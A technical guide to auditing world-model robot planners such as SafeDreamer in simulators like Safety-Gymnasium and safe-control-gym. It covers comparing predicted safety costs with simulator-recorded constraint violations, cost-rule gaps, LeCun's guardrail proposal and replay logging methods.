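# Testing world-model planners in simulators that record true constraint violations

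## What is being audited, and why predicted safety needs a test

A world model is a learned model that predicts the result of an action. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes it as a causal step that takes an estimate of the world's current state and a possible action, and returns an estimate of the resulting state. Researchers train world models on recorded experience and use them to control robots, among other things. A planner searches over action sequences by running them through the world model, and picks one that the model predicts will turn out well.

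A good plan usually has to avoid constraint violations as well as finish the task. A constraint violation is any event that the rules forbid, such as a collision or entry into a hazard zone. The planner therefore also predicts a safety cost, a number that goes up when an imagined plan leads to a violation, and rejects plans whose predicted cost is too high.

Auditing such a planner means checking whether the plans it judged safe were actually safe. This is difficult on a physical robot because nobody has a full record of what happened. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) distinguishes the state of the world (every object and its position, velocity and other properties) from an agent's observations, which are always partial. A physics simulator computes the state, so it can record a violation that the robot's camera missed. Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated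 robot tasks with safety costs, is one place to run this check.

### One planning cycle

A small wheeled robot with a camera has to reach a goal on the far side of a room, and a circular hazard zone lies on the direct route.

The cycle starts when an encoder network compresses the latest camera image, often along with some memory of earlier ones, into a latent state. This is a vector of numbers that summarises what the world model has observed. The planner then proposes a batch of candidate action sequences, such as a few hundred ways of steering over the next two seconds. For each candidate, the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the following state, and so on to the end of the sequence. Other functions estimate a task reward and a safety cost for each predicted state, and their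 sums over the sequence are the plan's predicted reward and predicted cost.

The planner may then discard every plan whose predicted cost is above a limit, or keep them all and subtract a penalty from the scores of those with high predicted cost. It sends the first action of the highest-scoring plan to the wheels, discards the rest of that plan, and starts again when a new image arrives.

Control engineers call this routine model-predictive control. It dates back to the 1950s (LeCun, 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*), but learning the model and the cost function is newer.

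The search inside each cycle normally takes several rounds. SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a safety-aware planner built on a learned world model, draws random action sequences from a bell curve, keeps the best few, re-centres the curve on those and draws again. If enough of the sampled plans fall under the cost limit, it ranks those plans by reward. Otherwise, it ranks the whole batch by predicted cost and moves towards the plans with the lowest predicted cost. It outputs an action either way, so a robot that finds no safe plan can carry out one that its own model scored as unsafe.

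An error in the second half of the two-second prediction often does no harm, because the robot takes only one step before replanning from a new image. But replanning does not help if the encoder misses the hazard in every image, or if the robot is already moving too fast to stop by the time a new image corrects the prediction.

### What a limit on cost permits

The standard mathematical frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. The goal is to find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that does the following:

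maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and b is the limit. E is the expected value, the average over all possible runs.

Because the constraint limits only the average cost, it permits more violations than the word "constraint" suggests. Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if the robot enters the hazard zone and 0 if it stays out, with no discounting. With b set at 0.1, a robot that enters the zone on one run in ten meets the constraint, and can continue to do so indefinitely. If a run's cost can exceed 1, a robot with a cost of 5 on one run in fifty and 0 on the other forty-nine also meets it.

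In theory, setting b to zero closes this gap, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have zero probability. But Huang and colleagues observe that earlier safe reinforcement learning methods (which learn a policy by trial and error under a cost limit) still lead to violations when the limit is zero. They attribute this to policies that handle randomness in the environment poorly.

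A bigger problem for planners is that the formula above applies to the real environment, or the simulator that stands in for it, and the planner has no access to the real transition probabilities. It instead solves a substitute problem, which Huang and colleagues write as the same formula with the learned world model in place of the environment. The expected cost is then an average over futures that the model generates. A planner can satisfy the substitute formula exactly and still drive the robot through the hazard zone.

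### Harm, true cost and predicted cost

It helps to be precise about what "unsafe" refers to. Suppose the hazard zone in the example represents a wet patch on the floor, and water would wreck the robot's motor. The harm people care about is the wrecked motor.

Before the robot moves, the planner's own model assigns the plan a predicted cost. The simulator computes the true cost by applying a human-written rule to the full physical state. In this example, the rule adds 1 for every time step in which the robot's centre is inside the circle.

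True cost does not always match harm. The robot might clip the wet patch with one wheel while its centre stays outside the circle. This would ruin the motor but give a true cost of 0. Or its centre might cross a dry part of the circle, which would give a true cost of 2 but do no damage. Both mismatches come from the rule, so a perfect world model would not fix them.

Differences between true cost and predicted cost have a different cause. Suppose the latent state places the wet patch 20 centimetres to the left of its actual position. The planner picks a path with a predicted cost of 0, but the robot's centre spends three steps inside the circle. The cost gap, which is the true cost minus the predicted cost for the same plan from the same starting state, is 3. A positive gap means that the planner was too optimistic. A simulator audit measures this gap. It does not detect the wheel in the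 water, because the simulator's rule defines true cost and does not count that as a violation.

One reason a competent model might misplace a hazard is that it may not have been trained to track hazards specifically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and yet differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. This concern is stronger for the kind of world model LeCun prefers. In their conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss models that deliberately drop whatever details of the input they cannot predict. This is mostly a strength, since no model can predict every pixel of a video, but the dropped details might include a small puddle that rarely affected anything during training.

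### The guardrail proposal

Much of the interest in auditing these planners comes from a claim that they offer a general route to safe AI. The main advocate of this claim is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta for years and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which develops world models.

LeCun's 2022 paper describes an agent with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and cost. The cost module combines an intrinsic cost, set by the designers, with a trainable critic that estimates future intrinsic cost. For a robot, the intrinsic cost would include terms for hazards such as excessive force or dangerous heat. LeCun says training must never change it, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". By March 2024, his diagrams showed the safety terms in a separate box. His Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven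 AI* (LeCun, 2024) split the planner's aims into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and a guardrail objective made of immutable safety terms. He said such systems would be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." The planner applies the guardrail costs to every state along the predicted path.

Outside the technical material, LeCun has put it more strongly. In an interview published as TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that a system with hard-wired objectives "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". In a 2025 LinkedIn post, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he gave "Don't run people over" as an example of a simple, low-level guardrail. In February 2026 he argued with Yoshua Bengio, another 2018 Turing Award winner, who wants AI systems that predict without pursuing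 goals. LeCun replied that a system should have goals and "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints", in a statement reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). AMI Labs similarly writes of agents planning "subject to safety guardrails" in its description of itself, which is reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs Real World Real Intelligence*.

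This approach has several advantages. A guardrail cost is explicit, so people can read it, argue about it and change it, which is much harder with a tendency spread across a network's weights. The planner computes the cost for every plan, including plans for situations that never came up in training. LeCun contrasts this with language models, where fine-tuning covers common questions but leaves out a long tail of prompts, which he and Manyika discuss. Prediction also lets a robot avoid some dangerous trial and error. In LeCun's example, a self-driving system might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast ends badly, while a decent model of physics would have predicted the skid. An auditor can also log the predicted cost and compare it with what happened.

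The design does not support some of the strong wording. In the 2022 paper, the planner minimises a sum of costs, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a safety penalty. "Must abide" would require a planner that rejects any plan that breaks a guardrail. A module called the configurator also adjusts the weights in that sum to suit the task, and LeCun himself cautions that complicated adjustments could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. The agent can also run in a fast mode, where it acts directly on a reactive policy trained to copy the planner's choices. This mode does not use the world model or the cost, so no guardrail check takes place before the robot acts.

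A designer could fix all of that by using hard limits, fixed weights and no fast mode, but the planner would still enforce its guardrails on imagined outcomes. The guardrail term may be immutable, but its input is a state that a trained encoder estimated or a trained world model predicted. If that state has the puddle in the wrong place, the motor can get wet even though the guardrail works as designed.

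The planner's search makes the problem worse because, as Wang and colleagues warn, it can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner imagines 1,000 plans, of which 900 go round the wet patch and 100 cut across it, and that every plan that cuts across reaches the goal sooner. If the world model has a 98% chance of correctly flagging each crossing, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one crossing gets a predicted cost of zero is about 87%. The planner would then pick such a crossing, because it is faster than any of the 900 plans that go round. Real errors cluster, so the 87% is only an illustration. Still, a model can be right about nearly all plans and wrong about the one that the robot carries out. Repeated rounds of search can add to the problem, since each round draws its new plans from near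 the best plans of the previous round.

LeCun's own texts partly address this problem. The 2022 paper says predictions can fail because the world may be random, the state estimate may be incomplete, or the model may have had too little data or capacity. In the 2024 lecture, LeCun suggests having the model generate several possible futures and planning for the worst of them. That should help with randomness, but it helps less with the other two problems, because even the worst future the model can generate may omit a real hazard, such as a wet floor.

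Early evidence is mixed on how much this matters in practice. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, some of them using only camera images, so planning inside a learned model can work. They also say that earlier world-model methods fell short of that in several environments because the models were inaccurate about the agent's safety. Both groups of planners relied on predicted costs, and the only way to find out how far to trust those predictions was to run the agents and measure the costs they actually incurred.

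## Choosing a simulator that records true violations

A physics simulator stores the exact position and velocity of every object in a scene. Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface for reinforcement learning environments, includes tasks that run on the MuJoCo physics engine. These tasks store the positions of bodies and joints in an array called `qpos` and their velocities in another called `qvel`. When the robot acts, the engine converts the action into forces, advances the simulation in steps of a few milliseconds, and computes which objects are touching.

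A human-written rule then turns this information into the true cost. For a forbidden zone, the rule measures the distance from the robot to the centre of the zone. For a collision, it checks whether the list of contacts includes one between the robot and the obstacle. For a speed limit, it compares the robot's velocity with a threshold.

"True" here means true inside the simulator. MuJoCo's documentation describes its contact model as one of several approximations to physical reality, and the model allows two surfaces to push on each other while they are moving apart. The approximation hardly matters when a wheeled robot bumps into a pillar, but it matters more when a gripper holds a wet cup, because a small error in friction can determine whether the cup falls.

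Most robot simulators can do all of this. For an auditor, the main differences are which safety rules they include, how realistic their camera images are, and how easily they can return to an earlier moment.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring whether reinforcement learning agents respect safety constraints while they train. In each task, a robot does a simple job on a cluttered floor, and the environment reports a safety cost separately from the task reward. The two are separate because, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a safety penalty folded into the reward produces unsafe behaviour if it is small and may stop the agent from learning anything if it is large. The separation also lets an auditor compare the reported cost directly with the planner's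 predicted cost.

Safety Gym depended on a software package that received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite directly on MuJoCo and added more robots, more tasks and better images. Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer already runs on it.

Three of the robots come from Safety Gym. Point moves on a plane, using one actuator to drive and another to turn. Car has two powered wheels and a third that rolls freely, and Doggo walks on four legs. Ji and colleagues added Racecar, which steers with its front wheels, Ant, which has four legs and eight motorised joints, and a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. Point is the best robot for a first audit, because a legged robot can break a constraint just by stumbling.

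The wheeled and legged robots perform several tasks. In Goal, the robot moves to a series of target positions. In Push, it moves a box to them, and in Button, it presses whichever button lights up. In Circle, it is rewarded for fast laps of a circle but must stay within a central area. In Run, it dashes across the map, and in Velocity, it is rewarded for forward speed up to a limit.

Goal, Push and Button each have three difficulty levels, and level 0 contains nothing unsafe. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards and one vase at level 1, and ten of each at level 2. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new random layout, so a planner cannot do well by memorising a safe route.

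### What triggers a cost in Safety-Gymnasium

The constraints test different parts of a world model. A hazard is a circle painted on the floor with no physical effect, so the model only has to locate it and predict the robot's path. A vase moves when the robot hits it, and a gremlin moves by itself. The rules below come from Safety-Gymnasium's page on fixed objects, its *FreeGeom* page on movable ones, and its *Safe Velocity* page. The gremlin row follows Ray and colleagues' description.

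| Constraint | What triggers the cost | Size of the cost | What the world model must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot's position falls inside the circle | Grows towards the centre | Where the robot and the circle are |
| Pillar | The robot touches it | Flat | Whether the robot will hit a fixed obstacle |
| Vase | The robot touches it, displaces it or makes it move too fast | Flat for contact; grows with distance or speed for the others | How an object reacts to a push |
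| Gremlin | The robot touches it | Flat by default | Where a moving object will be |
| Wrong button | The robot touches a button other than the target | Flat | Which button is the target |
| Boundary wall | The robot crosses it from the inside | 1 | The robot's path near an edge |
| Speed limit | The robot's speed exceeds a threshold | 1 | The robot's own motion |

Some objects incur no cost at some levels. In Goal level 1, the robot can hit the single vase without the simulator recording a cost. In level 2, the simulator records a cost when the robot touches a vase or makes it move too fast, but by default not when the robot leaves the vase out of place. An auditor who reads only the general description of vases would expect costs that never appear in the log.

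Hazards need particular care because Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium calculate their costs differently. By default, Safety Gym's costs were 1 for any unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Safety-Gymnasium's documented formula for a circular hazard multiplies a weight by the robot's distance inside the edge. If the radius is 0.2 metres and the weight is 1, a robot at the centre has a cost of 0.2 per step, and a robot one centimetre inside the edge has a cost of 0.01. Twenty steps at that distance from the edge therefore have the same total cost as one step at the centre, whereas Safety Gym's default would give totals of 20 and 1.

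Flat and graded costs are both reasonable, but mixing them invalidates an audit. If a planner learned its cost function from flat costs and the auditor logs graded ones, the predicted and logged costs will differ even when the planner predicts the robot's path perfectly. A configuration setting can also flatten graded costs before the environment returns them. Driving a robot into the middle of a hazard and printing the cost is a quick way to check which version the environment returns.

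### Reading the cost and choosing the observations

Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page gives the call that advances the simulation by one step:

`obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(act)`

Here `act` is the action, `obs` is what the robot observes afterwards, and `cost` is a single number giving the true cost for that step. `terminated` shows whether the episode ended because of something in the task, and `truncated` shows whether it ended because time ran out. Ordinary Gymnasium environments return the same items without `cost`, so most existing reinforcement learning code needs only a small change.

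The older Safety Gym put the cost in `info`, with one entry for each kind of violation and another for the total. The separate entries are worth logging in either version, since a total of 1 could come from a hazard or a pillar.

The robot's observations matter as much as the cost signal. By default, the robot detects objects with simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, the simulator checks whether each object of a given type is in range and, if so, fills in a reading for the object's direction. Each type of object has its own lidar, which detects only that type. A vase in front of a hazard therefore does not hide the hazard, and the robot never has to work out what type of object it has detected.

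That makes lidar a good choice for testing whether a world model predicts motion correctly, but a poor one for testing perception. A planner that does well with lidar might still fail with a camera because its encoder drops a hazard from the latent state. To test perception, Safety-Gymnasium has versions of its tasks that use camera images, with or without depth, and have "Vision" in their names, as in `SafetyPointCircle0Vision-v0`. Some of the scenes are more detailed than Safety Gym's plain shapes, including a construction site with fuel drums and a race track with grass at the sides. They still look like computer graphics, so a good result on them is weak evidence that a planner will work with a camera in a real warehouse.

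In their experiments on the benchmark, Ji and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 per episode. On Goal level 1 with the Point robot, an ordinary reinforcement learning method with no safety constraint averaged a cost of 48.20. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a safety penalty during training, averaged 22.87, which met the limit. With flat costs, an average of 22.87 is about 23 unsafe steps in every 1,000. Because the limit applies only to the average, an auditor who wants to know whether a planner ever enters a hazard needs the log of individual steps.

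### safe-control-gym

Safety-Gymnasium makes it easy to see that a planner was wrong, but its complicated physics can make the reason hard to find. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) offers much simpler systems: a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Even the largest can be described by a state of six numbers.

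The simulation runs on PyBullet, another physics engine, but the environment also provides the equations of motion in symbolic form. A program can evaluate them, differentiate them or give them to a planner in place of a learned world model. If the planner breaks a constraint with the learned model but not with the equations, the learned model is probably the cause.

Constraints are also formulas here. Each is a function of the state and the action that must stay at or below zero:

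c(x, u) ≤ 0

where x is the state and u is the action. Suppose the cart must stay within one metre of the centre of its track. The function is then the cart's distance from the centre minus 1. At 0.95 metres its value is −0.05, which is safe but close, and at 1.2 metres it is 0.2, which is a violation. The environment returns these values at every step, so the log shows near misses as well as violations. A flat cost would be 0 both at 0.95 metres and at the centre of the track.

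An auditor can also use safe-control-gym to make the simulated world differ from the planner's model in a controlled way. The simulator can vary the drone's mass or the pole's length, add noise to the actions or state measurements, and push the robot with an outside force such as wind. It can repeat the same disturbance in later runs, which makes comparisons between planners fair.

Yuan and colleagues' own experiments show why this is useful. They had several controllers fly the drone along a path using a model whose physical parameters were 150% too high. A standard model-predictive controller, which relied on the faulty model, broke the constraints more than one that learned a correction from data and stayed further from the limits where its predictions were less certain. Because the researchers had chosen the error, they could connect it to the violations. An auditor testing a learned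 world model usually has to discover the error first.

However, these systems have little in common with a robot in a cluttered room. Yuan and colleagues designed the suite for low-level control and did not focus on vision. A planner could do well on all three systems and still be unable to recognise a hazard in an image.

### ManiSkill and LIBERO

Robot arms raise a different problem, because an arm has to touch things to do its job. A rule that counts every contact as a violation would penalise each successful grasp. The rule has to specify which objects the arm may touch, and perhaps how hard.

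ManiSkill and LIBERO are widely used simulators for this kind of work. ManiSkill uses the PhysX engine and can run many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor. Its tasks include picking up objects, stacking blocks and inserting pegs. LIBERO runs on MuJoCo and contains 130 household tasks, each with a written instruction and human demonstrations. Researchers often use it to test robot models that follow language instructions.

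Both simulators check whether the robot completed the task, but neither has a standard safety cost like Safety-Gymnasium's. They hold the information needed to compute one, including the position and orientation of every object and a record of contacts. ManiSkill can also return the force between a chosen pair of objects.

Suppose a LIBERO instruction tells the arm to put a bowl on a plate, and a wine bottle stands nearby. An auditor could count a violation if any part of the arm touches the bottle, or if the bottle tilts by more than 45 degrees. The first rule would count a gentle, harmless brush, while the second would miss even a hard knock that leaves the bottle upright. Neither rule is right for every purpose, so the auditor should write the rule before seeing the planner's results, when it is harder to pick whichever threshold makes the planner look good.

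Researchers can also add a robot arm to an existing safety benchmark. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Objects Manipulation in Safety Critical Coordinated Tasks* describes a version of Safety Gym with a Panda arm and custom cost functions for grasping household objects such as a teacup. This approach keeps the separate cost signal but lacks the ready-made tasks and demonstrations of the manipulation simulators.

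### Comparing the simulators

An auditor often needs to return the simulator to the moment when the planner made its prediction, then run the whole plan from there. This mostly means restoring positions and velocities (`qpos` and `qvel`), but some tasks have other variables too. In Safety-Gymnasium's Button task, a ten-step timer starts when the robot presses the correct button, and the simulator records no cost for touching a wrong button until the timer runs out. The task's code stores this timer outside `qpos` and `qvel`, so if an auditor restores only those two, the same contact can have a different cost the second time. A similar problem can arise with arm controllers that store a target position.

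| | Safety-Gymnasium | safe-control-gym | ManiSkill | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | MuJoCo for most tasks | PyBullet, plus symbolic equations | PhysX | MuJoCo |
| Image realism | Moderate; synthetic scenes with colour and depth | Low; not designed for vision | Moderate to high, depending on the renderer | Moderate; synthetic household scenes |
| Constraint types | Zones, contacts, boundaries, speed and joint limits | Formulas on state and action | No standard set; auditor writes rules from poses and contacts | No standard set; auditor writes rules from poses and contacts |
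| Binary or graded cost | Both, depending on the constraint and settings | Graded constraint values | Auditor's choice | Auditor's choice |
| Save and restore full state | Possible; copy task variables as well as physics | Possible; copy any disturbance settings too | Built-in functions for simulation state | Built-in functions for simulation state; check the arm controller |

Safety-Gymnasium is the best place to start for most audits of a world-model planner. Goal level 1 with the Point robot is especially convenient because hazards are its only source of cost, so an unexpected cost has few possible explanations. Running the same planner with lidar and then with images gives a first indication of whether perception is the problem, although each input needs its own trained world model.

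safe-control-gym suits questions about physical error, such as how much extra mass a drone can carry before the planner's safety predictions stop being reliable. ManiSkill is a better fit for an arm that needs a large number of test runs. LIBERO makes sense when the world model already learned from LIBERO demonstrations, or when the audit concerns plans that follow written instructions.

### What the cost log leaves out

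A flat contact cost doesn't measure severity. MetaUrban, a simulator of city streets, by default assigns a cost of 1.0 to a crash with another vehicle, whether it is a scrape or a head-on collision. The physics engine usually has more detail than the cost rule uses. For example, EnvPool, a package that runs many environments in parallel, includes the external forces on each body in the observations for one of its MuJoCo tasks. An auditor who cares about damage could log forces like these, or the robot's speed at contact.

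The cost misses near misses for a similar reason. A robot that passes one millimetre outside a hazard has a cost of 0, the same as a robot across the room, even though a slightly different starting position could have led to a violation. The simulator has the positions of the robot and the hazards, so the auditor can record the smallest distance to each hazard alongside the cost.

A simulator can miss a violation because of when it checks for one. One action usually covers several physics steps, and a cost rule may run only after the last of them. If the robot hits a pillar and bounces off before the rule runs, the log won't include the contact. Checking contacts at every physics step fixes this but slows the simulation.

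Other events add no cost because nobody wrote a rule for them. In the harder Push tasks, the robot moves a box around a floor with pillars. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation lists a cost for the robot touching a pillar but no cost for the box. The robot could ram the box into a pillar at full speed, and the true cost would be 0 as long as the robot itself did not touch the pillar or enter a hazard. In a warehouse, a collision like this could crush a package and damage a shelf. As with the wheel in the wet patch, the error is in the specification, not the world model.

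Safety-Gymnasium lets users change its cost formulas, so an auditor could add a term for hard contact between the box and a pillar. This works well for harms that can be described with positions, speeds and forces. It is much harder to write a formula for a robot startling someone or blocking a doorway they need. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully cover safety constraints that centre on people, and none of its standard navigation tasks includes a person.

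## Recording what the planner predicted and what then happened

The simulator supplies the true cost, but an auditor has to extract the predicted cost from the planner, which normally computes it for thousands of imagined plans and then discards it. The auditor needs to know where this number appears in the code and what the planner does to it before comparing it with the limit. SafeDreamer is a good planner to practise on because its code and trained models are public.

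### How SafeDreamer picks an action

With the settings that Huang and colleagues published, one decision works like this:

1. The encoder combines the latest observation with a running memory of earlier ones to produce the latent state.
2. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a bell curve. If the robot's input is a list of numbers instead of images, it adds about 25 more from a network trained only to earn reward.
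3. The world model runs each sequence forward, and a cost model predicts a cost for every imagined step. The planner adds these up, giving later steps slightly less weight.
4. The planner scales each total up to a full episode and compares the result with the cost limit.
5. It ranks the plans below the limit by predicted reward, or the whole batch by predicted cost if too few qualify.
6. It fits a new bell curve to the top-ranked plans and goes back to step 2. After six rounds it draws one sequence from the final curve, and the robot carries out the first action.

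The scaling in step 4 uses this formula:

scaled cost = (predicted total ÷ H) × L

Suppose the planning horizon H (the number of steps in a plan) is 15, the episode length L is 1,000 and the limit is 25. A plan with a predicted total of 0.3 scales to 20, so it passes. A plan with a predicted total of 1, from a single violation, scales to about 67 and fails. The cutoff is a predicted total of 0.375.

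A total of 0.3 could mean a predicted 30% chance of one unsafe step. The planner accepts this because a robot that took the same risk in every 15-step stretch would average 20 unsafe steps per episode, which is within the limit. A plan classified as safe may therefore still have a fair predicted chance of a violation. Huang and colleagues set their limit at 2.0 instead of the conventional 25, which lowers the highest total the planner accepts to 0.03. They avoided zero on the camera tasks because a learned cost model can return a small positive cost even when the robot is safe, so a limit of zero might rule out every plan.

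The scaled cost is calculated as if the rest of the episode will be as bad as the next 15 steps, which turns one predicted violation into 67, so it should not be taken as a serious forecast of the episode. An auditor should therefore log the unscaled cost of each step, which also lets them apply a different limit later.

In step 6, the sequence that the robot starts to follow is a fresh draw from the final bell curve, so the planner has never scored it or checked it against the limit. It will usually resemble the plans that passed, but if half of the top-ranked plans go round a hazard on the left and half on the right, the centre of the new curve is their average, which goes straight through the hazard. To get a predicted cost for the chosen plan, the auditor has to run the drawn sequence through the world model separately.

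OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning methods, includes a planner called Safe ARC that uses the same scaling and a similar fallback. But Safe ARC has several world models and at each step takes the highest cost that any of them predicts, so its predicted cost is closer to a worst case than an average. Its code logs how many plans met the limit and the highest, mean and lowest predicted cost, but an auditor would have to add logging for the cost of each plan.

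The limit can also change during an episode. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, object that the type of search SafeDreamer uses treats its cost estimates as exact. Their planner resets the limit at every decision, using the predicted costs of plans that a trained policy suggests, and sometimes carries out the policy's action instead of its own plan. For such a planner, the log needs to record the limit in force at each decision and which component chose the action.

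### Why a low episode cost is not enough

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five main Safety-Gymnasium tasks, averaging the cost over ten episodes of 1,000 steps. On the camera versions, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a world model, with 94.3% lower cost. On FormulaOne, a race-track task with camera input, SafeDreamer's average episode cost was 0.43, compared with 56.36 for DreamerV3, a world-model agent with no cost limit. DreamerV3 earned more reward (32.2 against 25.3).

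Those figures come from the BSRP-Lag variant, which uses the world model to train a policy in advance and does not plan when it acts. An audit of planning needs one of the two variants that plan online, OSRP or OSRP-Lag. OSRP follows the steps above, while OSRP-Lag also subtracts a cost penalty when it ranks the plans that passed.

Even for those variants, a low episode cost would not show that the predictions were accurate. Huang and colleagues point out that the robot starts each episode in a safe area, so it can get a cost of zero by never moving. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) ran SafeDreamer on harder tasks and found something similar. In a C-shaped maze, a four-legged robot controlled by SafeDreamer had an average cost of 13, well within the limit of 25, but never reached the goal. They attribute the low cost mainly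 to the robot staying where it was.

They also ran SafeDreamer on Goal level 1 with the Car robot, where it had a reward of 6.6 and a cost of 0. Their own method had a reward of 18.3 and a cost of 21.72, under a cost limit of 40. SafeDreamer's zero cost could come from good predictions, or from a cost model that predicted hazards where there were none and so kept the robot away from most of the floor.

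A high episode cost is hard to interpret too. *PIGDreamer* (2025) describes a later safe world-model agent that averaged a true cost of 6.0 per episode against a limit of 2. Its predicted costs may have been too low, or training may have failed to bring its behaviour within the limit. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the averages.

Violations can happen even when the predictions are perfect. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the real simulator in place of a learned world model. It still struggled to stay safe on Button level 1, which has moving obstacles. They attribute this to its short planning horizon of 15 steps, beyond which it had no estimate of violations.

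### What replanning does to the comparison

A plan's predicted cost isn't directly comparable to the cost of the episode, because the two come from different sequences of actions. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so a plan of 15 actions covers 60 steps. Because the robot carries out only the first action of each plan, an episode of 1,000 steps consists of the first actions of 250 different plans.

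Suppose a plan has a predicted cost of 0 but would take the robot into a hazard on its tenth action. After the robot has taken three actions, its camera has a better view of the hazard, and the planner changes the route to avoid it. The episode cost is 0, which matches the predicted cost, even though the prediction for the original plan was wrong.

The comparison can also make an accurate prediction look wrong. Suppose every plan the planner finds at first leads to a violation, and the robot starts on one with a predicted cost of 2. If the robot followed that plan to the end, the true cost would be 2. But in the next cycle the planner finds a plan that avoids any violation, so the episode cost is 0 and the prediction looks too high.

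Adding up the predicted costs of all 250 plans would overcount hazards, because a single hazard ahead of the robot can appear in ten plans in a row and be counted ten times.

In open-loop replay, the auditor restores the simulator to the moment of the decision and runs all 15 actions without replanning, so that the predicted cost and the true cost refer to the same actions from the same starting state. A closed-loop run, which is an ordinary episode with replanning, is still the better guide to how often the robot will break the rules in actual use, so both costs are worth logging over the same 60 simulator steps.

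### Saving each decision

The planner must not change during the audit, so the auditor first freezes the encoder, the world model, the cost model and any other trained parts. For OSRP-Lag, the auditor also freezes the size of the cost penalty, which the planner adjusts during training according to the costs of past episodes. If these adjustments continued during the audit, the planner would rank plans differently at the end than at the start.

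Published checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) make this easier. Huang's *Model Card for SafeDreamer* lists more than 80, with file names that give the date, algorithm, task and random seed. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2024) published the code with commands for loading a checkpoint and running it without further training. The auditor should record the full file name, since two checkpoints for the same task can differ in algorithm or seed.

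At each decision, the log should then include:

- the full simulator state, with any timers or other task variables and the state of the random number generator
- the observation that the planner received
- the latent state, including the running memory
- every candidate plan, with its predicted cost at each step and whether it passed the limit
- the final sequence that the planner drew, with its predicted costs
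- whether the planner had to use its fallback

The log includes the latent state because an image alone is not enough to reproduce a prediction. If a hazard left the camera's view a second ago, the planner's only record of it is in the latent state.

Wang and colleagues recommend a similar record for each candidate plan, with the predicted and reference values of its reward, cost, constraint status and smallest safety margin. They found no established protocol for this kind of comparison, so anyone who makes such a comparison should describe it in full.

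Storing every plan is fairly easy, but replaying them all is much harder. With the Point robot, each plan has 15 actions of two numbers each and 15 predicted costs, or 45 numbers in all. Six rounds of 500 plans at each of 250 decisions make 750,000 plans per episode, which take up about 135 megabytes at four bytes per number. Replaying each plan takes 60 simulator steps, so checking a single 1,000-step episode would take 45 million steps.

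### Replaying chosen, rejected and random plans

The closest published example of this procedure is *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), which studied vision-language-action policies for robot arms. These policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 16 sequences of ten actions. Bolla saved the simulator's state, ran a sequence, recorded any violations, and restored the state before trying another. To build a training set, Bolla did this for all 16 sequences at 46,202 decisions.

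Bolla's main finding shows why an auditor should replay several plans from the same state. Bolla trained models to predict which sequences of actions would lead to a violation and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the test mixed sequences from many states, the models given the proposed actions scored between 0.778 and 0.864, but a model given only the state also scored 0.864. The models could detect a dangerous situation, such as an arm close to a glass, without predicting which movement would knock the glass over. When they had to rank the 16 sequences from a single state, the scores fell to between 0.551 and 0.560.

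The lower scores are the relevant ones because a planner has to choose among plans that start from the same state. Replaying only one plan per decision during an audit could leave this weakness undetected.

#### Checking that the replay is exact

Replay is only useful if the simulator returns to the saved state, and very small errors can matter. In one test, Bolla used the simulator itself to pick the safest sequence. The choice was safe in every case where the policy's default was unsafe and there were both safe and unsafe options. When Bolla then shifted the objects that the robot was not touching by a median of 0.01 millimetres, the share of safe choices fell to 82%. This result rests on 50 decisions, and tasks differ in how sensitive they are, but it is a good reason to restore the state exactly.

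Two checks catch most problems. The auditor can replay a plan twice from the same saved state and confirm that the costs are identical. The auditor can also replay only the first action of the chosen plan and compare the result with the next state saved during the episode. These states should match because the robot carried out that action.

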